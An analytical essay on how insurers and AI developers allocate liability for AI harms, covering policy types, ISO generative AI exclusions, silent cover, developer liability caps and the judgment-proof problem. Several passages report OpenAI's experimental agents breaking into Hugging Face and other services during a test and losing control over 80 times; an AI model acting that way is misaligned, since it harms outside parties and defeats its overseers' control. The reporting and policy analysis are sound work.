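Suppose a tutoring company ran a chatbot for teenagers from 2024 to 2027, and former students sue in 2034 over injuries that began while they were using it. The company's insurers started excluding AI-related claims at some point in between. Who pays depends on the type of policy.

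| Cover the company bought | Who pays in 2034 |
|---|---|
| Occurrence policies, with AI excluded from 2026 | The 2024 and 2025 insurers, for injury in those years; a court decides who bears the rest |
| Claims-made policies, and the 2034 policy covers AI back to 2024 | The 2034 insurer |
| Claims-made policies, and the 2034 policy excludes AI | The company alone |
| Claims-made policies, and the company reported the problem in 2029, before the exclusion | The 2029 insurer, if its policy accepts early reports |

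Insurers may still owe money in the 2040s on occurrence policies that companies bought in the first years of generative AI, before insurers had decided what to do about it, as they did for asbestos on policies from the 1960s. They charged no separate premium for this risk and cannot tell how much they could owe.

Claims-made policies protect insurers from that outcome, so a company that paid for cover in every year it ran the chatbot can have none when the students sue. Many of these policies let a customer report a problem that may lead to a claim, and any later claim then falls under the policy for the year of the report. But the customer must know of the problem to report it, so the provision is least useful for latent harm.

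Insurers have a fair argument for selling claims-made cover. If they had to price injuries that might surface in 2045, many would refuse to cover AI at all, and a claims-made policy at least pays for harms that surface promptly. Professional, cyber and directors' liability policies in the United States are mostly claims-made, and so are the employment practices policies that pay for discrimination suits. Leung and colleagues report that employment practices insurers now demand documented controls on AI bias and are tightening their cover. If an employer switched on a screening tool in 2021 and has never tested it, a rejected applicant's future suit would fall under the policy in force when the applicant sues, and the terms of that policy have not been written yet.

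## The AI exclusions of 2026 and who bears the loss

Since January 2026, American insurers have had a standard generative AI exclusion that they can attach to general liability policies. ISO published the wording in July 2025, and insurers began filing it with state regulators a month later, as Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026). The exclusion removes doubt about whether a policy priced for accidents such as falls on wet floors also covers a chatbot's mistakes. AI developers' contracts already leave most of the cost of those mistakes with the business that uses the model, so the exclusions determine whether that business is insured against them.

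### What the standard forms remove

The forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code. PropertyCasualty360 reproduces three exclusions that share this definition but apply to different parts of a company's cover. In a general liability policy, Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, invasion of privacy and copying another company's advertising.

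| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate policy for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 would both exclude a claim that a bakery's AI-written advertisement defamed a rival. If the bakery's chatbot wrongly told a customer with an allergy that a cake contained no nuts, CG 40 47 would exclude a claim for the customer's injury, but CG 40 48 would not. Insurers can attach either form to both occurrence and claims-made policies, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents.

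The definition may cover more than what most people call generative AI. Big "I" explains that ordinary AI processes data and makes decisions, while generative AI creates something new. But a decision is arguably a "response". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes thousands of defective parts on a production line before anyone notices. An insurer could argue that each pass was a "response", and the manufacturer could answer that this reading would make the word "generative" redundant.

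The forms also affect arguments about older policies that do not mention AI. According to PropertyCasualty360's analysis, ISO's general liability forms were never written with injuries from generative AI in mind, and the exclusions clarify this. The analysis adds that attaching an exclusion will generally reduce coverage, because nothing excluded AI before. An insurer facing a claim on a 2025 policy will cite the first point, and its customer will cite the second. The customer probably has the better argument, because an insurer can rely only on an exclusion it has written, as Merck's insurers found after NotPetya.

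### Berkley's wording and an exclusion for AI agents

W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote its own exclusion in 2025. Big "I" quotes it as excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes a version for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of employee benefit plans. That version also excludes claims over a company's failure to notice that material from someone else was AI-generated, and claims over the company's own AI rules.

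Berkley's exclusion is much broader than CG 40 47. It applies to every kind of AI, including AI that a supplier or adviser used without the policyholder's knowledge. An allegation that AI was involved can also be enough to trigger it, whereas under CG 40 47 the insurer ordinarily has to prove that generative AI was involved. Under Berkley's wording, directors could lose their cover because shareholders wrongly claimed that a chatbot had written a misleading annual report. CSIS emphasizes this point, perhaps too much. People who sue usually want the defendant to be insured, so a careful lawyer would leave AI out of the complaint where possible.

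On July 10, 2026, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. An agent built on a language model probably fits the existing definition, because it writes text and code. But if it sends the wrong chemical to a factory, the factory's lawyers may argue that the delivery caused the damage, not any content the agent created. An exclusion written for agents could rule out that argument.

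CSIS describes advice to corporate security chiefs to check how their cyber and technology insurance policies define a "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the policy may not pay for losses a rogue AI agent causes with the access its owner gave it.

### Filing an exclusion and attaching it

More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed them by April. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, searched state records up to July 31 and found 4,078 entries for generative AI exclusions, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

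These entries record permission to use a form and don't show how many policies carry it. An insurer that files one form across the country creates about fifty entries, and it may then attach the form to every policy it sells or to none. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the 2,369 entries, which cannot support the claim in its title, though the claim may still be true because these insurers sell a great many policies. The count also omits surplus lines insurers, which take risks that ordinary licensed insurers decline and generally do not need approval for their forms. Some of them were excluding AI before ISO's forms took effect.

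Published approval rates differ but can be reconciled. CSIS reports an approval rate of more than 80% for requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41% of generative AI exclusions by April 21 and rejected fewer than 1%, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. More than half of the filings Insuraviews tracked therefore had neither outcome, and regulators approved more than 97% of those they decided. In many states an insurer can use a form if the regulator does not object in time, so some filings may never receive a formal approval. The few rejections mostly concerned missing definitions, very broad language, conflicts with new state AI laws, and clauses that removed the insurer's duty to defend.

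Seven insurers made over 60% of the filings that Insuraviews studied, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and other excess policies, which also became much more expensive in the crisis of 1985 and 1986. One Insuraviews presenter thought the filings looked like "a coordinated market adjustment", and the presenters gave ISO's influence as a reason for the pattern. Insurers that all start from ISO's wording will tend to move together without any agreement.

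Nobody has published a count of the policies that carry the exclusions. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write ISO's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG has obtained the right to exclude AI but has no current plans to use it. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes insurers as having gone from "discussing to implementing". A founder of the AI insurer Testudo, who stood to gain customers from the exclusions, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately.

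Insurers also have reasons not to exclude AI. Almost every business now uses it, so an insurer that excludes it may lose customers to one that does not. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt the exclusions rapidly but told Insurance Journal that some may instead charge extra for the risk. The insurance broker Marsh argues against broad exclusions, and its chief executive, John Doyle, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Underwriters will probably add the exclusions first to excess policies and to the policies of customers whose use of AI worries them. Many commercial policies renew on January 1, so brokers should soon know more.

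### When AI is one cause among several

All three ISO forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, and none specifies how close the connection must be. Rosanes describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply to the whole claim.

Suppose the contractor asks a model how many brackets a balcony needs. The model answers eight when the right number is twelve, and the foreman does not check. The crew also uses bolts that are too short, and the balcony falls on a tenant. Many American courts read "arising out of" as requiring only some causal link. Under that reading the exclusion would apply, and the insurer would pay nothing. A court that required AI to be the main cause would have to decide whether the missing brackets contributed more to the collapse than the short bolts did.

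Some courts allow cover for a harm with an excluded cause if a separate, insured cause also produced it. In a 1973 California Supreme Court case, a man had filed down his pistol's trigger mechanism so that the gun fired too easily. While he was driving off-road with it in his hand, a bump made it fire and injure his passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a car, but the court required the insurer to pay because the altered trigger was a cause independent of the driving. By the same reasoning, the contractor's insurer might have to pay because of the bolts. If the only mistake was the number of brackets, the contractor would have to argue that the foreman's failure to check was an independent cause, which is harder.

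The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, points out that insurance cover usually depends on the legal nature of a claim, not the technology behind it. A biased rejection of a job applicant is an employment claim whether a manager or a program made the decision. An AI exclusion makes cover depend on the technology, so two identical injuries can be covered differently because one company used a chatbot and the other a telephone. Lawyers for injured people will therefore emphasize human errors, and insurers will search emails and software logs for evidence that a model contributed to them.

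Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, thinks AI will often be "impossible to unbundle" from the other causes of a loss. This supports Marsh's case against broad exclusions, but it could also help policyholders in court. If a business has used AI for nearly every estimate, letter and drawing, a literal reading of CG 40 47 would remove most of the coverage it paid for, and judges tend to resist readings that make a policy nearly worthless. No leading case has yet interpreted the new forms, and courts may take years to agree on them. They disagreed for well over a decade about the phrase "sudden and accidental".

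### Estimates of silent cover

Policies without an AI exclusion still provide silent cover for AI losses, as property policies did for malware before NotPetya. General liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to a Lockton Re statement quoted by CSIS, so they charge nothing for this cover.

Leung and colleagues tried to map where AI risk falls. Their matrix sets 55 threats, such as false output and deepfake fraud, against 14 products that advertise AI cover, six older kinds of policy such as cyber insurance, and six exclusions. Three people separately coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Language models helped find sources, but people made the final decisions.

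For 969 combinations, the coders found no public position or no relevant one. Of the other 461, they coded 52.7% as affirmative, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded. The affirmative share does not measure how much AI risk insurers cover. Leung and colleagues call it an upper bound because the coders worked mainly from public materials and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. The share also depends on which products were included. More than half of the columns are products designed to cover AI, and one small company's policy counts as much as all the standard cyber policies in the country.

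The coders also read ISO's forms narrowly, counting only 3 of the 55 threats as excluded, against 39 for Berkley's wording. If courts read ISO's forms as broadly as Berkley's, and the 36 extra combinations are currently blank, the affirmative share would fall to 48.9%. Leung and colleagues expect the forms to exclude more in practice than their count suggests.

A table that the Geneva Association adapted from Aon looks much worse. It compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a company needs only one of its policies to cover a loss, so a cyber policy's exclusion of bodily injury doesn't matter if the general liability policy covers it. The table, from October 2025, shows general liability and product liability covering bodily injury and property damage from AI defects, which is the cover that CG 40 47 removes.

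*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in silent cover. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that most of it is in cyber, directors' and officers', general liability and technology policies. Trout's report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents and therefore benefits if companies stop trusting their old policies. The estimate is still plausible, because nearly every business has older policies and few have bought AI insurance.

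The silent share of insurers' exposure is a poor measure of how well protected businesses are. Suppose insurers have $100 million of exposure to AI agents, $90 million of it silent. If they exclude agents from half of the silent cover, businesses lose $45 million of protection, but the silent share falls only from 90% to 82%. Silent exposure also may not lead to payment, since the insurer can still dispute the claim.

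Professional liability insurers seem to be moving fastest to state whether their policies cover AI. The broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026 they moved to either explicit AI cover or absolute exclusions. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding wording that expressly covers AI, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

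### Policies that name AI

Businesses can buy back some of the excluded coverage through specialist products. According to CSIS, the highest limits on these products are $25 million to $50 million per customer.

| Product | What it covers | Limit or main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, including false output and data leaks | Up to $50m per customer |
| Armilla | False or inaccurate output, underperformance, regulatory violations | Up to $25m per customer |
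| Munich Re aiSure | A model's failure to reach an agreed accuracy or error rate | A separate limit for each guarantee |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over AI output, including bodily injury | Claims-made; excludes companies that sell or customize models |
| AXA XL endorsement | Poisoned data, infringement, violations of the EU's AI Act | Only companies that develop or run their own models |
| Coalition endorsement | Responding to deepfakes | Response costs; stolen money needs other cover |

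The products differ in structure as well as size. Under aiSure, which dates from 2018, a company promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re pays if the model falls short. This suits a company that sells a fraud detector, but it does not compensate someone injured by a chatbot. AXA XL's endorsement excludes most businesses because it does not cover companies that only use services such as ChatGPT. In June 2026 the British insurer CFC added AI cover to seven of its existing types of policy.

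Rosanes reports that contractors cannot buy a replacement from an admitted insurer, meaning one whose customers a state fund protects if it fails. But Leung and colleagues list an AI liability product for small businesses that HSB, a Munich Re company, launched in March, so the gap may be closing. Available cover has also not matched the losses so far. *Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion study to their matrix, compared cover with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

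### A $5 million judgment over a solvent

Suppose a hardware retailer's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a paint solvent is safe to use indoors without ventilation. He uses it in a closed workshop from 2026 to 2028. In 2031 doctors diagnose a permanent lung injury, and he sues the same year. The court finds that the chatbot's advice was the only cause and awards him $5 million. The retailer has bought $5 million of general liability cover every year, and its policies lack the widest pollution exclusion, which some insurers would apply to solvent fumes.

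| The retailer's cover | Insurers pay | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence policies, no AI exclusion | $5m | nothing |
| Occurrence policies with CG 40 47 | nothing | $5m |
| Occurrence policies with CG 40 48 | $5m | nothing |
| Occurrence policies, with CG 40 47 only from 2027 | $1.67m or $5m | $3.33m or nothing |
| Claims-made policy for 2031, no AI exclusion, covering injuries since 2026 | $5m | nothing |
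| Claims-made policy for 2031 with CG 40 47 | nothing | $5m |

CG 40 48 makes no difference here because a lung injury is bodily injury. CG 40 47 removes the whole payment and probably the insurer's duty to defend the lawsuit, in which case the retailer would also pay its own lawyers.

The outcome in the fourth row depends on which asbestos rule the court applies. The 2026 insurer would pay a third of the loss if the court divided it by years of exposure, and all of it under the all sums rule. New Jersey's exception for years when nobody sold the cover might also make the insurer pay in full. But the insurer could reply that Testudo and others were selling AI cover in 2027 and 2028, and that the retailer chose not to buy it. An uninsured company could therefore do worse in court if a small specialist market existed than if nobody sold the cover.

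With claims-made cover, the retailer depends on the wording of its 2031 policy, as the tutoring company did on its 2034 policy. If that wording excludes AI, a Testudo policy could fill the gap, since it covers injuries from relying on AI output. But the retailer would have to keep renewing the Testudo policy for three years after the last wrong answer.

Most retailers that buy $5 million of cover split it across policies. If this retailer had a $1 million general liability policy and a $4 million umbrella policy above it each year, and only the umbrella insurer excluded AI, a single year's cover would pay $1 million and the retailer would bear the other $4 million. This could become common, because insurers have filed many of their AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies.

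The retailer might avoid the exclusion by pointing to a second mistake of its own. If its website had also left out the manufacturer's warning about ventilation, a court that followed the California pistol case could treat the missing warning as an independent cause and order the insurer to pay, even with CG 40 47 attached to the policy.

The developer that supplied the model would pay very little. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event that caused the liability, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. The retailer had paid $200,000 in that period, so it could recover at most 4% of the judgment and would bear the other $4.8 million. The cap applies to the agreement as a whole, so if ten of the retailer's customers had suffered the same injury, the developer would still owe no more than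 $200,000, or $20,000 for each. Because developers typically promise nothing about a model's performance in these contracts, the retailer might struggle to recover even that.

The date of the event also affects the cap. If a court decided that the event was the first wrong answer, the cap would depend on what the retailer had paid by then. If the developer persuaded the court that the event was the diagnosis in 2031, three years after the retailer stopped paying for the service, the cap would be zero.

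Developers make an exception for intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringed someone's rights. The promise does not cover bodily injury, discrimination or defamation, so the retailer would have more protection against a claim that its chatbot copied a rival's advertisement than against a claim that it damaged a customer's lungs.

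If the retailer has only $1 million and no insurance, the injured man can collect at most $1.2 million, including the developer's share, and bears the other $3.8 million himself. But the cap does not bind him, because he never signed the developer's contract. He can sue the developer directly if he can show that its model was defective, and his compensation would then depend on the developer's assets and insurance.

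## AI developers whose possible losses exceed the cover on sale

OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025, the Financial Times reported (Criddle and Harris, 2025). That is enough to cover sixty judgments the size of the one over the paint solvent. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, as Insurance Journal noted, but everyone agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI might owe. No later figure is public.

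### More cash than cover

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, each have far more money than insurance. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, and The State of AI puts its mid-2026 valuation at $852 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading.

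| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for AI risks | Up to $300m (October 2025, disputed) | Not public |
| Money | About $60bn raised (by October 2025) | $131bn on hand (October 2026) |
| Value of the company | $852bn (mid-2026) | About $1.75tn (November 2026) |

For losses of ordinary size, the lack of insurance may not matter to victims, because the developer may have enough cash to pay them itself. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million titles. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover but only a little over 1% of the cash Anthropic now holds. An insurer normally has more capital to spare than its customer, but Anthropic's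 cash is roughly six to nine times the premiums cyber insurers collected worldwide in 2025, depending on the estimate used.

Victims of a much larger harm would have to share that cash with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the company went bankrupt, its suppliers could claim for the broken contracts, though for less than the full price because they could resell the computing power. Suppose victims were owed $200 billion and suppliers $300 billion. If both groups ranked equally, $131 billion would pay both about 26 cents on the dollar.

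The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI has considered insuring itself with investors' money. Criddle and Harris report that it also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer it would own. A captive with one customer does not spread risk. If OpenAI paid $5 billion into it and then faced a $5 billion claim, OpenAI would still bear the whole loss. But the captive would hold the money separately, so if OpenAI failed, the $5 billion would mostly go to people with claims under the captive's policies, rather than being open to every creditor as it would be in OpenAI's own accounts.

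### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement an American company must file before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers might also lack the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Anthropic said its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

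Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of in an S-1, because shareholders find it hard to sue over a risk they were warned about. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages, so its warning of a catastrophe is weak evidence that one is likely. However, Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing the danger down to sound like a normal company.

Anthropic's warning about insurance capacity is right about the largest disasters and probably wrong about some very large ones. American property and casualty insurers hold roughly $1.1 trillion of capital, and the world's reinsurers hold more than $700 billion, with some overlap between the two. A $1 trillion AI disaster would use up most of that capital, which also has to pay for storms, fires and car crashes. A $50 billion disaster would use far less, and insurers survived September 11 and Hurricane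 Katrina, which were about that size.

Insurers will risk only a small part of their capital on any one customer. After almost seventy years of insuring nuclear power, they offer $500 million for each site. A much larger limit would also be expensive. Suppose insurers agreed to cover one developer for $40 billion and thought there was a 1% chance each year of paying all of it. The expected loss would be $400 million a year, and an 8% return on the $40 billion of capital behind the policy would add $3.2 billion, for a total of $3.6 billion. Insurers could charge less if the same capital also backed unrelated risks such as hurricanes, but even at half that price the developer would pay more than four times the expected loss.

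Sellers also reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. A familiar kind of indemnity is a developer's promise to defend business customers against copyright claims. If a court ruled that a model's output infringed copyright, thousands of customers could claim on that promise at once. If 3,000 of them each faced $500,000 in damages and legal costs, the developer would owe another $1.5 billion. A developer that makes such promises accumulates risk much as an insurer does, but without policy limits.

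### A company can lose only what it has

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed what happens when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a developer has $100 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the developer can pay at most $100 billion, so it expects to pay only $1 billion a year. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $9 billion.

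The developer therefore has too little reason to spend money on safety. Suppose it can take three precautions, one after another.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of disaster afterwards | Expected harm avoided | Developer's expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | $0.2bn | 0.7% | $3bn | $0.3bn |
| Outside testing | $1bn | 0.4% | $3bn | $0.3bn |
| Slower releases | $1.5bn | 0.2% | $2bn | $0.2bn |

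All three are worth their cost to the public, but a developer that considers only its own payments will stop after the first, leaving $7 billion of expected harm a year. Spending another $2.5 billion would cut that to $2 billion.

Shavell also showed that such a company has little reason to buy full insurance. In this example, it would pay at least $10 billion a year to avoid an expected cost of $1 billion. Some of the gap between developers' cover and their possible losses may therefore exist because developers are reluctant to buy insurance, as well as because insurers are reluctant to sell it. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

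The calculation changes if the developer's shares are worth much more than its assets. A disaster that destroyed Anthropic would cost its shareholders $1.75 trillion. A 1% yearly chance of that is an expected loss of $17.5 billion a year, more than the $10 billion of expected harm in the example, so all three precautions would be well worth buying. The judgment-proof problem returns if the harm is $10 trillion, or if the developer is worth only $20 billion. A high share price does more to deter a developer than to compensate its victims, because the price would collapse just when they needed the money.

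Reputation works similarly. Losing customers after a disaster reduces a company's value, which gives it another reason to be careful, but shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Customers must also know whose model caused the harm, so a developer whose chatbots slowly made some users depressed might keep its reputation for years.

Competition can discourage safety even in a company that would pay for all the harm it caused. Anthropic told investors that delaying or withholding a model could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. If a delay lets a rival take a developer's customers, the rival gains profits that the developer loses. Society loses much less than the developer, so the developer may refuse a delay that would be beneficial overall.

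### The break-in at Hugging Face as an insurance claim

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on July 21, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that the agents also got into accounts at four other outside services.

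Hugging Face was not using an OpenAI product when this happened, so the liability caps in OpenAI's customer contracts should not limit what OpenAI owes it. Hugging Face's losses are probably small enough for OpenAI to pay. It is less clear whether any insurance policy covers them.

| Policy | What a court might have to decide |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's cyber policy | Whether an AI agent counts as an intruder |
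| OpenAI's cyber policy | Whether it covers damage OpenAI's own agents do elsewhere, or only break-ins at OpenAI |
| OpenAI's policy for errors in its technology services | Whether an internal test is a service to anyone |
| OpenAI's general liability policy | Whether there was any "property damage", since the standard form does not treat electronic data as tangible property |

Rosanes writes in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most cyber policies require an unauthorized human intruder, or malicious code that a human has deployed. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *When AI goes off-script*, calls coverage "far from clear" because insurers wrote the policies without fully autonomous systems in mind. Hugging Face may have a better case than this suggests, because a court could treat access by OpenAI's agents as access by OpenAI, and courts usually read ambiguous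 wording in the customer's favor. If the insurer did pay, it could normally sue OpenAI to recover the money.

By late August the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley were assessing whether a rogue agent fits their policies' description of a cybercriminal, according to Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026). If they decide that it does, future victims will have cover. OpenAI would still need a policy that pays for harm to third parties. Rosanes writes that none of the AI products on sale was designed for a loss like this one. Neither company has announced a claim.

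OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research systems. Avoiding another bill from Hugging Face would hardly justify the pause, so OpenAI was presumably also worried about its reputation, regulators or a worse incident.

### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, the legal term for activities that endanger the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants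 a judge to impose penalties, order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky practices.

Insurance could pay very little of this, however much OpenAI had bought. California law forbids insurers to pay fines, penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the state's unfair competition law, as Bonta has. It also forbids them to pay for a policyholder's willful acts. In 2022 a California appeals court applied the rule on willful acts to a public nuisance case over lead paint. ConAgra had inherited the liabilities of a company that promoted the paint while knowing it was harmful, and the court held that ConAgra's insurers did not have to pay. If Bonta proved that OpenAI knew its tests would harm others, OpenAI's insurers could make the same argument. The argument would probably fail if OpenAI knew only that something might go wrong.

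Penalties are subject to the same limit as damages, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A court order to change how a company tests its models binds it even if it has no money, and can prevent harm, whereas damages come afterwards. But regulators and judges must know enough to choose the right precautions. Bonta complains that OpenAI gave his office mostly public material and redacted documents, although it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

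Criminal law can punish executives personally, and the threat of prison deters them even when their company could never pay for the harm. But many crimes require intent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the main offense under Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain unauthorized access, which no one at OpenAI appears to have had. Prosecutors would find it harder to use the Act against carelessness, which is the more likely cause of an AI disaster at a company that did not want one.

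### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A small developer can run out of money without a trillion-dollar disaster. Character.AI, the companion chatbot company, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, but these may not have caused the bankruptcy.

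Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. If a hundred families each had a $5 million claim against a company like this and no insurer paid, $32 million would give them about six cents on the dollar, and less after the company had paid its lawyers and any lenders with a prior right to the money.

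People who discover an injury later would be in a worse position. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the business free of most claims against the old company. The special rules that let trusts reserve money for future victims apply only to asbestos. If a former user first links her depression to the chatbot in 2033, the old company may have already distributed its money and the new owner may owe her nothing.

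She might also have trouble proving her case. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to Character.AI's sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Character.AI says the buyer will receive user data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects the teenagers' privacy, but their conversations may be the best evidence of any harm, and a bankrupt company has little money to preserve them.

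## What a lack of insurance would mean for AI governance

OpenAI reportedly had no more than $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in 2025, and more than 60 insurers have since asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers' reluctance to cover AI does not by itself show that it is too dangerous to allow. They also turn down risks when they have too little data to set a price or when many losses would happen at once, and neither reason implies that the activity does more harm than good. Companies that can't get cover must either give up AI or use it uninsured, with no insurer checking how they use it.

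### Three reasons to refuse

Suppose an activity earns a company $1 million a year and causes $3 million of expected harm. An insurer that understood the risk perfectly would charge at least $3 million, and the company would not pay. In that case, a regulator can infer from the missing insurance that the activity isn't worth the harm it causes, unless it also brings large benefits to people who do not pay for them.

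Worthwhile activities can lose their insurance too. An insurer with no past claims data adds a margin for uncertainty, which may make the premium too expensive for buyers. Correlated losses can also price buyers out, as the shared fault did in the earlier worked example, even though expected losses stayed the same.

Asbestos is the clearest case of insurers refusing to cover something because it was dangerous. Exclusions spread about half a century after doctors had linked the dust to disease, too late to protect most of its victims. Insurers have also raised false alarms. In 1986, nurse-midwives in some states could not buy liability cover at any price, though nothing suggests that midwifery had become more dangerous in a year.

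Nuclear insurers started in 1957 with too little data and too large a possible loss, and their coverage limit for each site has not kept up with inflation since. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that these insurers now pass less of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests that they trust their prices more. The size of the possible loss therefore explains the low limit better than a lack of data does, although the American pool also has no competitor pushing it to offer more.

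As insurers gained experience, they developed separate products for pollution and ordinary cyber break-ins. But more data does not make the losses from one event independent of each other. Lloyd's still requires its insurers to exclude the worst state-backed cyberattacks, and terrorism insurers still have a federal backstop 24 years after Congress created it.

| Why insurers refuse | Closest precedent | What they would still sell | Policy that fits |
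|---|---|---|---|
| The activity does more harm than it is worth | Asbestos | Almost nothing, even after testing the product | Restrict it, or require it to become safer first |
| Too little data to set a price | Pollution, early cyber insurance | Small limits at high prices, improving as claims accumulate | Incident reports, testing, clearer liability |
| Losses share a cause | Terrorism, state-backed cyberattacks | Cover for each customer's own failures, but not for the shared event | A pool or government backstop for the largest losses |

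A government that misreads why insurance is missing can make things worse. If it promises to pay the largest losses from an activity that does more harm than good, it subsidizes the harm. If it bans an activity that insurers merely do not understand, nobody gathers the data that would make it insurable. If it spends ten years collecting incident reports while thousands of companies come to depend on one model, it will have learned more about the danger but not reduced it. For harms large enough to bankrupt the company responsible, Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* recommends punitive damages.

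### What prices and limits can reveal

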